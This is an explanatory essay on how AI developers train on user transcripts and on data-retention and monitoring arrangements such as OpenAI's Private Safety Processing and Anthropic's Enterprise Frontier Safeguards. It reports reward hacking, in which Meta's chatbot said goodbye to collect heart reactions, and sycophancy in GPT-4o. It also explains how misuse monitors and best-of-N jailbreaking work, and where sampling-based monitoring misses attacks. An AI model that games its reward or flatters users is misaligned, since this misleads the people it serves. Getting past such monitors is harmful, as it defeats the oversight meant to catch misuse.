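# AI Use That Developers Cannot Observe or Train On

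## What a deployed model sends back to training

AI developers improve their models partly by training on records of how people use them. Here, a developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, not a company that hosts the model or builds a product on it. The record of one use, called a transcript, contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs, and any calls the model made to outside tools, such as a web search, with their results. When a developer uses transcripts, or signals drawn from them, to train its next model, this is called a training feedback loop.

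Much AI use never enters that loop. Some business customers have contracts that keep their data out, some people switch training off in their settings, and some run a model on computers the developer has no connection to. How much this matters depends on what the loop does.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes large sets of these numbers, called weights or parameters, along with code that interprets them. Training sets their values. The model receives a piece of text with the next word missing, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", and guesses the word. A training program compares the guess with the real word and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The guesses are close to random at first and become good after a very large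 number of repetitions. The model keeps only the adjusted numbers and no copy of the sentences.

Inference is the use of a trained model's weights to produce an answer. The model computes a likely next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout, however many questions the model answers. If the developer wants the weights to reflect anything in those questions, it has to collect the transcripts and use them in a separate training run.

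A model that predicts text well may still give poor answers, so developers add a further stage, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company first trains the model on sample answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward, usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

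### One transcript, from screen to weights

Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account describes a plan for a café and asks whether it will work. The model replies warmly, and the user presses the thumbs-up button.

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI therefore stores the conversation and may train on it, with any thumbs-up as a label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the whole cycle at Meta, using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Such labels are scarce, and users left a "Love" on only about one message in a thousand. Other signals need no click, such as whether the user continued the conversation or came back the next day.

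Developers then filter the data. OpenAI (2025) says it separates conversations from user accounts before using them to improve models, and uses a tool called Privacy Filter to find and mask names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in training data. The company also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to keep harmful material out. Filtering for quality is harder. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one, so Meta's data contained many cases that would teach a model to refuse less. Han and colleagues tried to remove these cases, but this helped little, and they relied on a separate safety reward to counter them.

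What is left of the transcript can then serve in several ways. A trainer might write a better answer to the café question, and the pair becomes an example for fine-tuning. The question alone can become an exercise for reinforcement learning, with the old answer thrown away. Or the answer and its thumbs-up can help to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what users will like. Meta built one from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user had left a Love and 0 otherwise. The team raised the share of Loves in the data from 0.1% to 10%, so that the reward model had enough positive cases to learn from. Its output was an estimate of

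P(Love = 1 | conversation so far, response),

the probability that this response, in this conversation, would receive a heart.

The chatbot's own weights change only at this stage. Meta had a larger model write four responses to each prompt and used the highest-scoring one to update the weights. Many of the prompts came from live traffic. Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored responses on their own sets of prompts. The helpfulness score was weighted 0.7, the safety score 0.3, and the Love score 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the model. A penalty kept each version close to the model it started from. One run took about 10,000 steps and used 256 high-end chips for a day or two. A single reaction is one label among a million, and it affects the chatbot's weights only through the reward model's estimate of what people in general like.

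Before release, the developer tests the new model. Meta's reward model was also useful at this stage, because its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had tracked the change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. The last test is usually an A/B test, in which the company gives some users the new model without their choosing it and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Transcripts can also serve as test material. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from the previous model's recent traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. After release, people's use of the model produces new transcripts.

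In Meta's A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the middle weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline. The version with the highest weight received 28% more, a rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%. The model's helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The model had also learned to get Love reactions by saying goodbye. People tend to leave one as they say goodbye, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight said goodbye in 2.8% of its messages, against 0.72% for the baseline, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises because the model exploits a flaw in how the developer measures success.

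### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar failure in public. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day, and users complained almost immediately about flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions one who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". OpenAI itself described more serious behavior, saying the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On April 28, it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

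In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no weights or ablations (runs that leave out one change at a time), so exactly how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the internal review found the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

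An extra signal can have this effect even while the old one stays in place. Suppose a frank answer to the café question scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone. With the thumbs score added at equal weight, the totals are 1.3 for the frank answer and 1.5 for the flattering one, so training now favours flattery without anyone having decided that it should. The order flips once the thumbs signal carries more than half the weight of the primary one.

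It is less clear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, published on April 29, describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of how the company shapes a model's behaviour, and blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post says the data was added in that update. Both can be true if OpenAI used the data in some other way for earlier versions.

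User approval also influenced the release decision. Engineers A/B tested a handful of the many candidate versions they had built. Users preferred the one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' judgment and released HH. Picking the version that users like best is also a form of feedback, and it would probably have favored sycophancy even without thumbs data in the reward.

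Going back to the late March version did not fully solve the problem either, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy in its next model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company took conversations representative of real traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Knowledge of how people used ChatGPT thus helped to repair a fault that user feedback had probably helped to cause, once responses were judged by something other than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

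That repair depended on OpenAI knowing what to measure. In the simulated experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained to get positive feedback learned to get it through manipulation, but often scored little worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Han and colleagues concluded that the Love signal mainly affected the chatbot's personality, and the GPT-4o episode was also about manner. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* credits users' conversations with improving accuracy and general capabilities, but gives no measurements. Coding work may give clearer signals about competence, and the company Cursor trains on live use of its AI code editor. But clicks on chat messages are weak evidence that training on user activity shapes what a model can do.

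### Processing, retaining, examining and training

After a user submits the café question, four separate things may happen to it. Processing, or inference, means running the weights on the text to produce a reply, which some computer has to do. Retaining means keeping a copy after the reply has gone out. Examining means that a person or a classifier checks the text, usually for abuse. Training means using the text, or a signal drawn from it, to update the weights.

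A company can easily do some of these without the others, though people often take a promise about one as a promise about all. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI retained conversations with people in acute distress, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not see the scale of the problem because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. A company can also check conversations without storing them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract for business customers, the developer stores no prompts or outputs after answering a request, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction, but staff cannot read any of it.

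The table shows five routes the café question could take. The first four are based on OpenAI's terms as of late 2026. Two of these go through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The fifth uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

| Route | Does the developer process it? | Retain it? | Examine it? | Train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
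| ChatGPT, training on | Yes | Yes, in the user's history; normally gone within 30 days of deletion | Yes: automated checks, and staff for abuse, support, legal matters or model improvement | Yes, it may |
| ChatGPT, training off | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but staff may not read it for model improvement | No, unless the user rates a reply |
| Business API, default terms | Yes | Yes, usually for up to 30 days | Yes, for abuse monitoring | No, unless the customer opts in |
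| Business API with ZDR | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | Automated checks only, apart from certain flagged images | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | No | No | No | No |

ChatGPT still saves conversations when training is turned off, and if the café owner then presses thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Even with training turned off, OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users access for sensitive security work, without a thumbs-up. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and detached it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. For business customers, OpenAI retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract. It may also hold an encrypted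 cache of a request's intermediate computations for up to 24 hours, and some API features store data despite the contract.

Every row except the first describes use outside the loop, meaning use whose transcripts never become training data for the developer. Unobserved use, whose content the developer cannot examine, is a much smaller class, and only the open-weight row fully belongs to it. ZDR fits only partly because OpenAI's software checks text that OpenAI's staff never see, and the check can produce a misuse warning without revealing the transcript.

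Other large developers make roughly the same distinction between consumer and business data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default and that business data is typically exempt. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies did not mention the practice, so the conclusion rests on a notice in its chat interface.

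Whether developers receive transcripts matters to a dispute about how AI capabilities will grow. Some people expect AI to make leaps beyond anything in its training, much as humans built science and industry although natural selection never shaped them for either. Others argue that training will shape every large capability gain, because new abilities would show up in transcripts and the next round of training would act on them. This argument depends on the transcripts reaching developers. If developers receive nothing from a large share of use, and AI systems still become more capable there, for example through better tools or stored notes, then abilities could grow without training having shaped them. The open questions are how much AI use never reaches the developer's training, how much AI systems improve in that use, and whether those improvements are enough to refute the claim that training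 will shape every large gain.

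## Business contracts that keep data out of training

Business contracts usually keep a customer's transcripts out of training, but they differ in how much text the developer may store and examine. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much of this text they need to examine as their models become more dangerous in the wrong hands, but the dispute was not about training.

### OpenAI's tiers

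OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 1, 2023, unless the customer explicitly opts in. This default applies to every API feature. Customers can negotiate data storage terms.

The default 30-day abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as a classifier's output on whether the text looks like misuse. OpenAI can keep a log longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people. Some features also store "application state", the data they need to work, such as an uploaded file or the history of an ongoing conversation.

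Customers can apply to OpenAI for two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. It does not limit application state, so every feature still works. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) keeps content out of the logs in the same way but also limits application state. Under ZDR, OpenAI's servers ignore instructions to store responses on the main interfaces for generating text. Customers approved for either arrangement become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

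ZDR suits requests that OpenAI can answer without keeping the data afterward, such as writing text, transcribing speech or generating most images. It cannot cover features that depend on stored data. OpenAI's list of ineligible features includes stored conversations, uploaded files, searchable document collections, batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs and hosted agents. Many of these keep data until the customer deletes it, though OpenAI still does not train on that data by default.

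ZDR has exceptions even for eligible features. Besides the flagged images and the 24-hour cache described earlier, a long request that runs in the background leaves its response on disk for about ten minutes, and any outside service the model calls follows its own retention rules. More importantly, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models after written notice, so a ZDR contract does not guarantee ZDR for future models. OpenAI can withdraw it in two ways. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can store content that its classifiers flag, and staff can read it. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and staff cannot read it unless the law requires them to.

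### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *API and data retention* similarly promises that data retained by an API feature is never used for model training without the customer's express permission. Its version of ZDR has exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse. Under the misuse exception, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flag a session as a policy violation. It also keeps safety classifier results for ZDR customers, so it has a record of what its software concluded about the text even when it hasn't kept the text.

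Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) covers the standard interface for generating Claude's responses. It also covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when a customer uses it with a business API key or through an Enterprise plan with ZDR enabled. It does not cover the chat products in the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files, and transcripts from its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, until the customer deletes them.

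Both companies therefore exclude their hosted agents from ZDR. A customer that wants long-running agents and zero retention has to run the agents and store their memory itself. Anthropic supports this with a memory tool that lets a model write notes and read them in later sessions. The tool is eligible for ZDR because the notes stay with the customer, so an agent can accumulate experience without the developer keeping a copy.

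### Access through cloud platforms

Businesses can also use Anthropic's models through a cloud provider. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the cloud provider processes the data on the customer's behalf, and its retention terms apply instead of Anthropic's. With Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic handles the data under its own terms.

For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft grants zero data retention (ZDR) at the level of a customer's Azure resource. ZDR keeps prompts out of the abuse-monitoring logs and away from human reviewers, but the customer's own application logs, saved chats and stored files remain. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models in a private preview in October 2026, with a promise that business data would not be used to train models.

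These routes affect what a developer can see more than they affect training, since the default for training is the same on all of them. If the text stays inside Amazon's systems, Amazon may be able to check it for misuse when Anthropic cannot.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It requires all prompts and outputs from these models to be kept for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Covered Models have capabilities that are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. The rule first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models*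 lists both, along with their successors up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added in November.

The change affected only organisations with ZDR, because text from consumer and ordinary business accounts was already stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retained data stays within Amazon's cloud for Bedrock customers and within Google's for customers of its agent platform, so the text did not always go to Anthropic.

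Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are only visible across many requests. Its main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If one person tries the same thing 300 times in a month and most of the prompts fail, a filter can detect the pattern only if it has access to the earlier requests. Anthropic makes a similar argument about espionage and extortion campaigns, where the individual steps may look like ordinary technical work.

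The original June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to open a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers opened these conversations with tools that blocked copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

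Many customers still objected. In regulated industries, rules often limit who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people allowed. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data may also have to notify its own customers and amend its contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that retention by the AI provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same, but called it essential for catching attacks of this kind.

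### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative to Anthropic's approach, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which is meant to find patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem, and added that an agent can drift away from what its user wants over a long task, for instance by carrying on after someone has told it to stop. But it disagreed about the remedy, arguing that requiring customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with promises they have made to their own clients. The Next Web reports that the Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

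Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be routine research, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes in detail how the system works, based on OpenAI's implementation guide. When a safety classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer may not set its storage to delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption key,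 OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. OpenAI's automated systems examine related records together. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, and can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

This design stores less than Anthropic's rule does, since it stores only referred and sampled exchanges. That could make it more likely to miss the attacks that prompted it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system samples 1% of requests and an attack consists of 100 requests, each harmless enough that no classifier refers it. The system needs at least two stored requests to compare anything, and the chance of storing that many is about 26%. At a sampling rate of 5%, it would be about 96%. The system's ability to catch an attack spread over many requests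 therefore depends heavily on the sampling rate and on how readily the first classifier refers exchanges. Houze's example, with just two conversations, would be hard to catch by sampling alone.

OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22. It had also promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers that set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI also offers a version that stores the content on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is the Private Retention arrangement mentioned above, formerly called "Eyes Off". This arrangement is the closest to Anthropic's June rule, but a large difference is that staff normally cannot read what the classifiers flag.

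### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed course less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on September 1, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

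Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from enterprises. The word "drops" slightly overstates the change, because the temporary ZDR option applies only to the Fable models, for customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a request to a Covered Model from a workspace without retention returns an error, unless Anthropic has authorised an exception.

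Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. The window helps detect stolen credentials, for example, because a thief's requests may look just like an employee's until the system compares them with what that account normally does. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more elaborate case from the company's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

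When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its own storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in the stored data. No Anthropic employee needs to review anything. The September announcement does not specify what signal, if any, Anthropic receives.

A customer-managed encryption key sits in the customer's cloud account, but Anthropic's software can still use it. The cloud provider logs each use, so the customer can see when Anthropic's systems use the key.

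Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) announced the public beta of EFS on November 23. As of early December, EFS is available directly from Anthropic, through Claude Platform on AWS, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment, so Anthropic does not do the monitoring.

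By this point, the two companies had arrived at nearly the same design. The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two systems that followed.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | All prompts and outputs | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a rule samples | Prompts and outputs over a rolling window |
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on some platforms | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
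| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default; eligible customers can use their own | The customer can add a key that OpenAI does not have | The customer, with Anthropic's systems using the key |
| Who reviews flagged text | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer receives | The text itself, where Anthropic holds it | Category and severity of the alert | Not specified in the announcement |
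| Does the developer train on it? | No, without the customer's permission | No, unless the customer opts in | No |

### Objections to monitoring without access

Critics of both systems object that "zero data retention" is no longer an accurate name. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without some record of it. The customer now keeps that record. Convective notes that a company that signed up for zero retention may find itself holding a month of encrypted AI conversations, which its own retention policy then has to cover. MindStudio, a software vendor, objects on similar grounds that under EFS Anthropic no longer holds the text, but its systems keep standing permission to read it.

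I think these objections are right about the name, but they matter less to customers whose main concern is who can read their data. If a bank is not allowed to show certain files to outsiders, it matters whether software or a person at another company reads them.

Gogia considers the design entirely workable and sees the difficulty in verifying that only software reads the text. When OpenAI announced PSP, The Next Web noted that nobody outside the company could confirm that PSP traced patterns without any employee reading the text. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses possible technical guarantees in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even from the machine's operator. Another is remote attestation, in which a machine proves cryptographically which software it is running. A customer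 that can verify the software no longer has to take the developer's word for what happens to the text. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because a proof about one version of a program is little evidence about the version that replaces it.

Giving up access also weakens safety, which was less of a problem under Anthropic's original rule. An investigator who can read the conversations can tell a security researcher from an attacker, but one who sees only "cyber, high severity" has to ask the customer. Asking works when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials, but works badly when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's design deals with this partly by sending OpenAI enough information to suspend an account. If Anthropic's flags go only to the customer, EFS relies more on limiting who is eligible and on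 the real-time classifiers, which keep running. Attackers who spread their work over several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot when each company holds its own records.

How much this matters in practice is unknown, since neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes, these customers are a self-selected group of large buyers. Their approval is decent evidence that the privacy terms are workable, but not that the monitoring catches attackers.

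### Why more monitoring does not mean more training

Some people may have suspected that Anthropic wanted the data from its June rule for training, since the company felt the need to deny it. Its September announcement said that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will." Its API documentation has the same condition. Pogorelec reports a more specific promise for EFS, that the data is not used to train models or classifiers. The pages on the 30-day rule are less explicit. They describe the purpose as "safety work", which could include improving a safety classifier, although the September statement seems broad enough to exclude that.

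These are all the company's own statements, and customers cannot inspect a training run to confirm them. I see little reason to doubt them, though, because Anthropic made the promise to banks and law firms with the means to sue, and breaking it would risk the business that the company changed its retention policy to protect. The promise does allow training on a customer's data if the customer gives permission.

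OpenAI's position is the same in substance. PSP changes where the text is stored and what OpenAI's software can compare, but not the no-training default. The whole dispute, from June to December, was therefore about observation. Under plain ZDR, a developer's software could check each request only once, as it passed through, whereas the newer systems let it review weeks of use. This reduces the amount of use that is unobserved, or at least poorly observed, but not the amount excluded from training.

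This limits what developers can learn about capability gains from monitoring. Suppose a bank runs an agent that keeps notes on its own mistakes and, after six months, reconciles accounts far better. The monitors look for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so this improvement should not trigger an alert. If the agent instead became good at breaking into the bank's internal databases, the monitors might well detect it. OpenAI would then learn the alert's category and severity, but the transcripts showing how the agent had improved would remain in the bank's storage, and OpenAI could not train on them without the bank's agreement.

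## Consumer opt-outs and privacy law

Developers of consumer chatbots may usually train on a conversation unless the user opts out, which is the opposite of the default in business contracts. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro are under the same training terms as free users. Data-protection law limits what developers may do with these conversations, but other laws and some court orders require developers to keep or check more of them than they otherwise would.

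### Settings in the main chatbots

The table gives the terms for three chatbots in the second half of 2026. They come from OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The Gemini default comes from King and colleagues, who read the companies' policies as of May 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
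|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | Improve the model for everyone | Model improvement | Keep Activity |
| Default | On | On, with a choice at sign-up | On |
| Effect of switching off | No training on new conversations | No future training on old or new chats | No training on future chats |
| Storage with training on | In the user's history until deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in training pipelines | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
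| Storage with training off | Same as with training on | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; up to 30 days' storage | No training | No training; 72 hours' storage |
| Feedback with training off | May release the whole conversation for training | May release the whole conversation, with storage for up to 5 years | May release the last 24 hours of chats, with storage for up to 3 years |

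OpenAI and Anthropic treat old conversations differently when a user opts out of training. OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations, so someone who opts out on Tuesday has no assurance about Monday's chat. Anthropic leaves both new and old chats out of future training runs, but it does not remove old chats from runs already in progress or from finished models.

Gemini users who opt out of training also lose their lasting chat history, because Google then keeps their chats for only 72 hours. ChatGPT once had the same drawback, and participants in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) left training on to keep their history. OpenAI offered a form that let people opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article that few would find. OpenAI has since made chat history and training separate settings.

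A single opt-out setting may not cover all of a user's data or every use of it. ChatGPT has a separate control for voice recordings, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another for extra material from the user's coding environment. Even if a user has opted out, Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses to detect misuse. Google's setting does not stop the company from using anonymised data from chats to improve its services.

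King and colleagues found that Microsoft offered an opt-out for Copilot chats. It did not train on uploaded files or data from users under 18, and said it removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta and no limit on how long the company kept chats.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until August 28, 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice, which new users would make when they signed up and existing users would make in a pop-up window. After October 8, nobody could continue using Claude without choosing.

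Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change less favourably, as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on the data unless the user disables the setting. King and colleagues read it the same way. This description and the more favourable one are both fair, since Anthropic asked every user to choose, whereas OpenAI leaves the choice in a settings menu, but someone who clicked through without reading would contribute data.

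The storage period also rose from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. A conversation from November 2025 could therefore still be part of a training run in summer 2030. The longer period covers only chats started or resumed after the change, and deleting a chat removes it from future training.

Anthropic said the data would help later models with coding, analysis, reasoning and detecting misuse. The new terms cover Claude Code when used through a consumer account. These coding sessions are probably more useful than ordinary chats for building capabilities, because the transcript often shows whether the program ran and passed its tests.

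### How many people opt out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the share of users who switch training off. The closest figure comes from the AI code editor Cursor, which said that 50% of its users had "privacy mode" on, preventing training on their code (Willison, 2025). But according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, so many of those users never chose it. Programmers also often work on code that belongs to an employer, so even without the team default, the figure would be a poor guide to how many ChatGPT users opt out.

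Surveys point to a much lower opt-out rate for chatbots. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each person was shown four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations, while 46% of those shown chat deletion said they had used that. About 157 people would have seen each control, so the 14% is some 22 people. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 19%. These users may also have been more likely than most to opt out, because their conversations were unusually private.

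*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% did not know whether companies could train on their data, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not train on it. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. Since people are unlikely to change a setting they don't know about, the share who had deliberately opted out is unlikely to have been much higher than 14.1%.

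Awareness may not have improved much since. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with the practice. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it sells a private alternative, but its awareness figure is close to the British one.

People may also misunderstand what the opt-out switch does. Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study could not tell whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others doubted that the company would respect their choice. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) wondered whether opting out had cut off their access to ChatGPT's voice feature. One complained that OpenAI had renamed the setting without updating the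 guides.

The wording and position of the choice probably have a large effect on how many users opt out. In a small laboratory study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), no participant looked for ChatGPT's training or memory settings during the first set of tasks. When the researchers added a panel that displayed both settings, eight participants explored them and five used at least one. Anthropic's compulsory choice may therefore produce a higher opt-out rate than ChatGPT's menu. For ChatGPT, a rate of around 10% would fit the evidence, but so would 5% or 20%.

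### Selection bias

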